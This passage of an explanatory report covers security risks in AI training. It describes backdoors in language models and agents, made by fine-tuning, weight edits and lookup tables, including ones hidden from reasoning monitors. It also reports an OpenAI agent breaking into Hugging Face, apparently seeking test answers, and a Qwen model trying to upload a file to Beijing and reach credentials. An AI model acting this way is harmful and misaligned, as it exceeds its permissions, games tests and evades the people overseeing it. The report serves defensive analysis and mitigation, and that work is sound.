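Syros and colleagues say that this extra training recovers most or all of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended up better than the original at terminal tasks, so a user might prefer the poisoned version. For the larger model, it is true only if tasks that ran out of time are excluded, and a user waiting for an answer would count them. The original models had no extra reinforcement learning, so a clean model with the same training might have beaten both the original and the poisoned version.

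The team had made the recordings with Claude Code, a program that connects a model to the tools on a programmer's computer, but the backdoor often worked in other programs too. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded in Claude Code in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, a similar program, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a different way. The team could also make a backdoor work in only one program, so a company that tests a model in a different program from the one it uses may miss the backdoor.

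The successful backdoors made the model mention the trigger in its written reasoning before acting, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could have caught these attacks. When the team removed such remarks from the training data, the attacks' success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. But Syros and colleagues cite other research in which models learned to act on an attacker's instructions while their reasoning looked harmless.

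Their paper doesn't say how much the training cost. The fine-tuning ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and the reinforcement learning ran on four chips. Many cloud companies rent such chips by the hour.

### Backdoors for under $100

Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, a Taiwanese news report from July 2026. She teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, from the French site Developpez.com, reports that a backdoor planted this way can run code remotely or steal confidential data, and stays inactive until particular conditions occur.

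Training the larger Olmo 3 model cost at least 27,500 times as much as the attack. The attacker pays little because the original developer has already paid for the model's abilities. A buyer may have trouble telling a reputable company's model from a stranger's modified copy.

Other demonstrations cost even less. ProjectDiscovery, another company that sells security tools, spent under $50 to make a model with 7 billion weights steal credentials when it met a trigger phrase, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a post on a site for programmers. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of under $30 per backdoor in experiments at Purdue and Stony Brook universities, where AI agents edited the weights of five small models that read images and text.

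These prices cover making the backdoor but not persuading anyone to install it, and a cheap backdoor may be unreliable. A headline cost should come with the three measures that Souly and colleagues used. The evidence is mixed for TechNews' other headline claim, that larger models are more dangerous. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, but Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two model sizes they tested.

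An attacker might attract users by offering a specialised model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model for one profession, adds a backdoor and shares the model on a hub. The backdoor's trigger is a combination of terms that people in that profession already use, so the victims activate it themselves. The agent then sends what it has stored about them to the attacker's server. For the router company, the equivalent would be a free model advertised as an expert on home networks, with a backdoor that ordinary questions about networks activate. The attack works only if the agent can both read stored user information and contact outside servers.

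### Backdoors made by editing weights

An attacker who can change a weight file doesn't have to train the model. In Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated an attack called Lazarus on neurons (small units of calculation, each with its own set of weights) that rarely become active. In one test described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Papailiopoulos changed 10 neurons in an agent model with 8 billion weights. The agent worked normally for three turns, met a common error message, and then told the computer to download and run an outside script. Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique after Papailiopoulos asked it whether such an attack was possible.

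*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen criminals use the backdoor technique. An attacker needs write access to the model's weights but could get it through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a model that a company developed itself is also at risk.

A defender who has the original model can easily find the edit by subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere. Papailiopoulos also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits without the original, but says that reliable detection requires the comparison. Comparing weights would help much less against a backdoor like the one Syros and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, because the changes are hard to distinguish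 from those of legitimate training.

#### BadEngram

In October 2026 Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, publicised a backdoor in a newer part of some models. The primary account is by two of its researchers, Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *BadEngram*. It concerns Engram, a design in which a model looks up short runs of tokens in a large table of learned values. A gate then decides, from the context, how much of the looked-up value to use. In simplified form:

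new state = old state + gate × looked-up value

The state is the set of numbers that the model passes from one layer of calculation to the next. The table is separate from the rest of the model, called the backbone, so an attacker can change the table's entries without altering the backbone. A defender who compared only the backbone with the original would find no difference.

Fogel and Cohen first tested this on a model they had set up for the purpose. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated on 0.1% of closely matched inputs without it. Accuracy on clean inputs was 99.6%. To check that the table was responsible, they restored its original values in one test, and in another they closed the gates, which sets the formula's last term to zero. Either change reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.32% or less.

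This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the figures come from a controlled model. The pair later tested a related lookup system in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized model. The attack applies only to models with such lookup tables, and the remedy is simple in principle: defenders can compare every weight file instead of only the backbone. Some press coverage adds no independent check. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), for instance, carries a notice that an AI assistant drafted it from the company's announcement and an editor checked it.

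### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A fine-tuned model starts with all of its base model's weights, and training adds a change to each:

new weight = base weight + change

Many companies save money by training only a small add-on to a model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one table in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and learns two narrow tables, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. The narrow tables have about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1% as many as the original. Removing the add-on restores the base model exactly, including any backdoor it had.

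A fine-tuned model therefore keeps the base model's abilities, factual errors and weaknesses unless fine-tuning happens to remove them. Training on the router company's tickets would correct bad advice about its products, which the tickets cover. It would do less about a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. Clean fine-tuning may only weaken such a backdoor, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, that a base model's provider can plant a backdoor and later use it to extract a customer's fine-tuning examples.

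Malicious loading code, by contrast, usually isn't inherited. When the router company saves its fine-tuned weights, it writes a new file with the new numbers but not the old instructions. The harmful code has already run on the company's machine by then, but the company's customers won't receive it with the model. Developers are more likely to pass on other files because they tend to copy them unchanged. One is the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects.

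A tampered template can insert hidden instructions into the prompt when a certain condition is met, which looks to the user like a backdoor in the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of such templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Unlike weights, a template is readable text, and Pillar Security says anyone who reads it can find the added condition. However, few people think of a template as code that needs a security review.

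### What a student inherits from its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gets none of the teacher's weights. For example, the router company could pay for a strong commercial model to answer 50,000 sample questions, then train its own cheaper assistant on the answers.

A student model learns whatever its teacher's answers show, so if the teacher recommends an outdated security setting, the student will too. A reviewer can at least look for this kind of flaw, because the bad advice appears in the text of those answers.

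Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a less visible kind, which they named subliminal learning. They told a model (the teacher) to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls 12% of the time and the student chose them more than 60% of the time. When the teacher had instead learned to behave badly, a student trained on its filtered number lists gave harmful answers to some neutral questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model gave none.

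In these experiments, the trait usually failed to pass between models that had started from different weights. Part of the explanation is a piece of calculus. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved a small distance in some direction, d. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output, for whatever text the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step to close that gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two movements is

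d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, their slopes differ and the argument no longer holds. The proof covers only very small steps, so it can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be in real training.

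Later research suggests the effect is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something else. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too. But given Clarke and colleagues' experiments with number lists, a harmless result on one batch of teacher data doesn't rule out the effect.

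Testing the teacher may not protect the student either. *Taught Well Learned Ill* describes an attack in which the teacher's backdoor is dormant, so tests don't detect it, but becomes active in students during distillation, even if the developer uses clean examples. A company that builds a small model from a large one therefore needs to test the small one as well.

### Three downloads

Three imaginary downloads show how far the distinction between code and learned behaviour helps the router company.

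The first is one of Syros and colleagues' poisoned models in a weight-only file. An antivirus scan finds nothing because there is no malware, and a digital signature would show only who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. The model may also pass ordinary quality tests. The company's best protection is to limit what the model can do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions. If the router assistant can only write text, the backdoor can make it give bad advice about firewalls but can't make it delete anything.

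The second download is an exact copy of a respected model, in a pickle file with one harmful instruction added. The model would pass every test of behaviour, and subtracting the original weights would give zero everywhere. The tests would also come too late, because somebody has to load the model to run them, and loading it runs the instruction. If the company has loaded the file, it should treat the machine as compromised and change any passwords stored there. The weights are sound, so a specialist could extract them on an isolated machine and save them in a safe format, but downloading the original would be simpler.

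The third is a capable model whose maker won't say which base model it comes from. The maker may have commercial reasons for silence, so this isn't evidence of tampering, but it rules out several checks. The company can't follow Microsoft's advice to compare every checkpoint with its declared base. If researchers report a backdoor in a popular base model, the company won't know whether the warning applies to the model it downloaded. It also can't tell whether a teacher it plans to use shares a starting point with that model, which affects the risk of subliminal learning.

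The company could try to identify the base model on its own by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model with the same dimensions as a well-known one and nearly the same weights almost certainly comes from it. Failing to find a match proves little, because the base model may be private or the maker may have trained its own version heavily since. If the maker offers the model only as an online service, the company has no weights to compare and can only ask the maker which base model it used.

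## Secrets that training gathers and models can leak

Besides the harm that poisoned data and tampered files can do to a model, training can expose sensitive information, either from the stored data or from the finished model.

Before the router company built its assistant, its tickets were in a support system that showed an agent one customer at a time. To train the assistant, the company exported all the tickets to a single file. A contractor cleaned one copy, and the training server holds another. The company keeps the file so it can retrain the assistant when it launches a new router or finds a better base model. A thief who gains access to that file can download years of tickets at once.

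Fine-tuning then makes a second, partial copy of the tickets. If the assistant can reproduce a ticket, its weights contain that ticket in some form, and so does every copy of the weights, including those in backups and on the cloud host. The access rules on the ticket file don't cover the weights.

### One ticket, four terms

Suppose a company trains a model on a support ticket in which a customer says her router keeps losing its connection and gives her name, her street and the router's password.

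| Term | Meaning | With this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model gives a training text a much higher probability than similar text it never saw | After her name and street, the model gives her password an unusually high probability |
| Training-data extraction | Someone gets the model to output memorised text | A stranger types the start of the ticket, and the assistant completes it |
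| Membership inference | Someone who already has a record works out whether the developer trained on it | A person with a copy of her message learns that the company used it |
| Model inversion | Someone without the records reconstructs them, or features they share, from what the model reveals | An outsider works out the pattern that support staff follow when they set temporary passwords |

Membership inference looks harmless here because the attacker already has the message. It would matter more for a model trained on one clinic's records, because an attacker who learned that someone's record was used would also learn that the person was a patient there.

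### How much models memorise

A model can complete a predictable sentence correctly without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare text from the training data with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave Olmo 2, a model with 32 billion weights, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from articles dated after that data ends, then checked whether it continued them word for word.

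When the continuation had to match for 10 tokens, the model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. When 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that was thought to be unseen but turned out to be in the training data.

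These averages hide large differences between texts. The same team tested the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on whole books, using a newer book by each book's author to set the threshold for memorisation. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

Much of what a model has memorised is still out of reach. If it produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is

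1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage has a 95% chance of being extracted within 100,000 attempts only if p, the chance of extracting it in one attempt, is at least about 0.00003. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met that threshold for word-for-word extraction, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Some other passages counted as memorised although p was close to 10⁻²¹, and a 95% chance of extracting one of those would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

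The 50-token test is a poor measure of whether a model has memorised passwords, which are only a few tokens long. Nobody can predict a random password from general knowledge of English, so even a short match would be good evidence of memorisation. A thief also needs the model to get far fewer than 50 tokens right.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier findings that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a text is repeated and prompt length. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on the same tendency. Safeguards on commercial models don't always prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests on four commercial models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, produced text from books without the testers trying to bypass their safeguards. Both models are now old, and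 their developers may have changed the safeguards since.

### Telling whether a record was in the data

Researchers often measure membership inference attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 18 attacks on the Olmo 2 models averaged only 0.68.

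Those attacks might be weak, so Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what an almost ideal attacker could do. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the Olmo 2 model with 1 billion weights, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The Allen Institute's published model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents, so any difference between the two models came almost entirely from them.

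Even with this comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main test identified only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised that to 31.4%. Combining results across documents gives stronger evidence. With 13 matched pairs, a tester had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had been trained on the collection. A publisher could therefore more easily show that a developer used its archive than an author could show that the developer used a particular article.

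Fine-tuned models reveal far more, because developers train them on small datasets, often several times over. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. They add up the increases in the correct token's log-probability, P, and the decreases, N, and use the ratio:

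score = P ÷ N

Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to the correct tokens in its training examples, even where it still guesses wrong. Those examples therefore tend to score higher on a test that looks for this increase. On Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, the test caught 99.0% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, the test caught 17.6%.

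At these rates, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many of the tested records are in the training data. If 100 of 1,000 are, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 9 false alarms among the other 900. A test that detects 3.8% of training records would find about 4 of the 100, so most of its alarms would be wrong, while one that detects 99% would find 99.

To run this test, an attacker needs the router company's base model, which is public, and the assistant's token probabilities, which a plain chat window doesn't show. The company could still fail a different test. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between how easily membership inference identified a text and how easily they could extract it.

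### Reconstructing faces

Researchers have studied model inversion mostly on systems that recognise faces. The attacker adjusts an artificial image until the system confidently labels it as a particular person, hoping the image will resemble that person's photographs in the training data.

These attacks have no reliable success rate because the usual way of scoring them is faulty. Researchers check whether a second face-recognition model, trained on the same private photographs, identifies the reconstruction as the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups and found that many images scored as successes did not look like the person.

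Published tests can also underestimate how much a model leaks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple changes to the attack raised the measured leakage on FaceScrub, the collection of celebrity faces, to between 1.16 and 6.59 times the standard figure. Defences that had reported the strongest privacy showed the largest increases.

### Live passwords in web crawls

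Some secrets reach training pipelines because programmers leave them on public web pages. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords, searched the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 release of Common Crawl. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 different passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another) that still worked when the scanner tried them. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand.

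Despite the title, Leon scanned the raw crawl, not DeepSeek's training data, which isn't public. A developer's filters would remove many of these pages. But 63% of the live secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. This repetition is worrying because it makes memorisation more likely. Anyone could already copy these keys from the web, but a model that has memorised one can still produce it after the owner removes it from the page. Truffle Security worked with the most affected services to cancel several thousand keys, which protects the owners even if a model has memorised them.

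### Breaches along the data chain

A thief doesn't need these techniques if the stored data is easier to reach. Two incidents in 2026 show how an outsider can reach it.

#### Hugging Face

In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes datasets on the site. The agent used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in that software, which gave it access to passwords on the processing machine and let it run its own code. It then moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

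The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well it could exploit software flaws. According to the later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face infers that the agent was looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking the site, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

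The damage to confidentiality was therefore small, but the route matters to any company that accepts outside data. Hugging Face's software ran code from a dataset on a machine that also held passwords to other systems. The router company would make the same mistake if its contractor's files could run code on the server that stores its tickets.

#### Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to call language models, and Mercor installed one. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded personal data.

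Accounts of the amount differ in emphasis. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of a complaint against the company, lists three alleged hauls, based on press reports:

- 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including interview recordings and copies of official documents
- 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

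Mercor (2026) says in its update that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a lawsuit covering more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1% of Mercor's experts, so both accounts could be true.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the breach might have exposed how AI developers train their models. These methods are commercially valuable, and knowing them could also help an attacker design data that a developer would accept. Mercor says the effect on customers was very limited because many of them work on their own platforms. It also says that all the leading AI developers have since given it more work.

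### Four ways to reduce leaks

#### Deduplication

Removing repeated text from training data makes individual documents harder to detect and extract. Banaei and colleagues inserted some documents up to 32 times and found that the effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Their test detected most documents only after the model had trained on them between four and eight times.

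Deduplication takes computing time, and developers sometimes undo part of it on purpose. The Olmo 3 team, for example, repeated high-scoring pages, which probably improves the model but makes those pages easier to detect. At the router company, removing identical tickets would miss a common kind of repetition. Each reply in an email thread quotes the earlier messages, so one password can appear in ten slightly different tickets.

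#### Removing secrets

A scanner can find API keys because many have a recognisable format. It is much worse at finding a password in an ordinary sentence, or a street name that identifies a customer. A stricter scanner will also delete harmless strings such as model numbers, which the assistant needs. The company should also change any password the scanner finds, because older copies of the file may still contain it.

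#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the program caps the size of each example's contribution to an update and then adds random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training process and S any set of possible models. The guarantee is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The formula also limits membership inference. The share of training records that any test correctly identifies can't exceed e^ε times the test's false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can identify more than about 2.7% of training records. With ε = 5 and the same false-positive rate, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

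The noise makes the model less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google says it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes less computation, but the company has to decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single tickets, a customer who wrote twenty has much weaker protection than a customer who wrote one.

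#### Synthetic data

The company could have a model write imitation tickets and train the assistant on those. The assistant's training data would then contain a real customer's address only if that model had copied one. The model needs real tickets to imitate, so the company has to check its output for the same leaks or train it with differential privacy. Imitations also tend to leave out rare faults, which are often why customers contact support.

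### Deleting a record

If the customer asks the company to erase her ticket, deleting it from the dataset keeps it out of future training but, as with false tickets, leaves the current assistant unchanged.

More training on other data weakens the trace but does not reliably remove it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early in one training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. The team then put the model through the full official sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average remaining effect survived.

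The company could test the deletion by asking the assistant for the customer's password. If the password appears, the deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the result proves little, because Cooper and colleagues' method can show that a model has memorised a text but not that it hasn't.

The dependable remedy is again to repeat the fine-tuning from the base model without her ticket. The company also has to find other tickets that quote it, delete old copies of the assistant's weights, and replace any smaller model trained on the assistant's answers. If her details were in the base model's pretraining data, the company has to rely on that model's developer to remove them, and copies that others have already downloaded won't change.

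## Accident or attack, and what has happened so far

A year after launch, the router company's assistant starts giving bad advice about firewalls. An attacker might have planted false tickets, but the cause could also be an honest mistake in the tickets or a new router that the tickets don't cover. The company has to find out which it was, because each cause needs a different fix.

### Four causes of bad answers

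| Cause | How it arises | At the router company | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Someone plants or alters data to change the model | A contractor edits replies so that they tell customers to switch off the firewall | Close the route, remove the examples, then retrain or go back to an earlier model |
| Unintended contamination | Harmful material gets in without anyone meaning harm | A support agent misunderstood the firewall settings for years | Correct the examples and retrain |
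| Bias | The data doesn't represent the cases the model will meet | Most tickets came from offices, so the advice suits offices and not homes | Collect the missing kinds of ticket and retrain |
| Drift | The inputs change after training | A new router has a different settings menu | Update the model with current data |

Bias here has its statistical meaning, an error that is consistently in one direction and so doesn't average out. Every ticket in a biased set may be accurate, in which case deleting tickets won't help. Drift can also occur without a fault in the original data.

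The Australian Cyber Security Centre classes low-quality and biased data as unintentional, but an attacker can also bias data deliberately. A rival could flood the support queue with accurate complaints about one router. The assistant might then learn to recommend against that router, and checking each ticket for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which is the worst response if someone has been poisoning that data. The usual response to an attack is to go back to an older model, but if the real cause is drift, that model would be even less suited to the new router.

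### Slow change and abrupt change

In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners say that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be caused by drift, and an abrupt, dramatic change by poisoning. They reason that attackers usually want a large effect quickly.

The agencies' examples of drift don't fit the rule. In one, a data pipeline switches from miles to kilometres, which would immediately ruin a model's answers. In another, a company merger may suddenly make ordinary employees' access patterns look like an attack.

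Abrupt change may still be evidence of an attack, but how much it should worry anyone depends on how common attacks are:

odds of attack after an abrupt change = odds beforehand × P(abrupt | attack) ÷ P(abrupt | accident)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 problems with a model is caused by an attack, and that 80% of attacks but 20% of accidents cause abrupt changes. Seeing an abrupt change then multiplies the odds of an attack by four, from 1:99 to 4:99, which is still a probability of only about 4%.

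The rule doesn't work for backdoors, because a backdoor may cause no visible change. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, even a backdoor that always works lowers the assistant's overall accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that models also have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when told to. A search for any behaviour that depends on particular words would therefore raise many false alarms.

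Slow poisoning also defeats the rule. Suppose the router company retrains every month and investigates if accuracy falls by two percentage points from the month before. An attacker who submits a few false tickets a week might lower accuracy by 0.2 points a month. That would never trigger an investigation, although after a year the assistant's accuracy would be 2.4 points lower.

The company could catch this by comparing each new model with one it trusted at the start. It would have to protect the test questions and the old results, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. The comparison would detect only a loss of accuracy, so to find the cause, the company would have to look at which answers had changed and which tickets, software updates or new products came before the changes.

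### Insecure code without an attacker

Coding models are the clearest example of harm from training data that nobody poisoned. Public code contains many security mistakes, and tutorials often leave out protections to keep their examples short. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the code programmers usually write, whether or not it is secure.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's coding assistant Copilot 89 programming tasks where a security mistake was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, gave more than 100 models 80 short tasks that could be completed safely or unsafely. The models introduced a known type of flaw 45% of the time, and newer and larger models did no better than others.

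These percentages depend heavily on the choice of task. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) used 200 real feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five in six working solutions were insecure. Because the researchers picked tasks on which people had already failed, this rate is not an estimate for everyday programming. All these tests predate the models of late 2026, which may do better.

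The rates also don't prove that insecure training code caused the flaws. A model may be able to write safe code but not do so because the user asked only for code that works. In some tests, models write safer code when the prompt mentions security, which suggests that this is part of the explanation.

A model's insecure coding habits also make an attack harder to detect, because a planted flaw may look exactly like a common mistake. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, illustrates the problem. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of tests when the request gave no background, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

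A politically sensitive word unrelated to the programming task made the model more likely to write insecure code, much as a trigger would. But the model also wrote insecure code without the word, and an increase of eight points would be a poor result for an attacker. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this. It suggested that the effect was an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

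### The Qwen upload attempt

The hardest case so far is from October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, reports that the model tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing. Alibaba had released the model in August, and people had downloaded it more than three million times, according to the German news report *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

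The test came from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. Cohere gave the model a command line and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), a French analysis of the published record, lists what the model did instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
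3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing, and asked for the response code, which would show whether the upload had worked.

Cohere's test machine had no connection to the internet, so nothing left it. The string was a placeholder and contained no user data. Just before these steps, the model's written reasoning called for a brief reply without any tools. It also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. Cohere sees that fault in about 1% of first responses from Qwen3.8 models and hasn't been able to connect it with the upload.

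#### How rare it was

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's estimate that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week.

Cohere published only one such record, and a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If there was exactly one attempt in 100,000 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. For the same busy service, that is about 3 to 560 attempts a week.

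*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model wrote a correct detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. We can learn almost nothing about such a rare event from one clean run. If it happens once in 100,000 actions, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

#### What the replays measured

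To look for the cause more efficiently, Cohere used prefilling, which means giving the model the beginning of its output and letting it continue. In 23% to 36% of continuations from part of a network command, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such host was an Alibaba service.

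In a further test, described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the upload command 64 times, stopping just before the destination so that the model had to fill it in. The model named 52 different hosts, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Some were invalid or looked like local network addresses. In another replay from an earlier point, swapping the order of two tools in a list changed how often the model went on to write a network command.

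Neither company's replays show how often the model starts an upload unprompted. The chance of an unrequested upload to a given place is a product:

P(upload to X) = P(starts an upload) × P(chooses X | has started one)

Check Point measured only the second factor. Cohere's prefilled tests also began after the model had started writing a command, so neither 23% nor 92% is the rate at which an ordinary user would see the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) recounts critics' objection that prefilling steers a model towards what the tester is looking for. That is a fair objection to the follow-up tests, but the original attempt happened without prefilling.

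#### Backdoor or training quirk

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Training could plausibly have caused it. Developers train agents in simulated work environments, and Alibaba's environments would naturally use its own cloud. If the model often practised uploading files to storage there, it might occasionally do so without being asked. Ivan Zhang, a Cohere co-founder, has seen Cohere's own models pick up strange habits in the same way.

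A backdoor and a quirk should leave different evidence:

| Evidence | If it is a backdoor | If it is a quirk | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Some input raises the rate sharply in fresh runs | The rate stays low and varies with small details | The same prompt gave a normal answer; nobody has found a trigger |
| Destination | An address the attacker controls | Plausible addresses of many kinds | 52 hosts in 64 replays |
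| Content | Something worth stealing | Placeholders like those in practice tasks | A test string |
| Other models | Behaviour specific to the tampered model | Similar lapses in models trained in similar ways | No controlled comparison |
| Training data | Examples pairing a trigger with an upload | Ordinary upload tasks | Only Alibaba can check |

The destinations are the most informative evidence so far. Microsoft found that when a backdoor's trigger is present, the randomness of the model's output tends to collapse, because the model has learned one particular response. Entropy measures this randomness:

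H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

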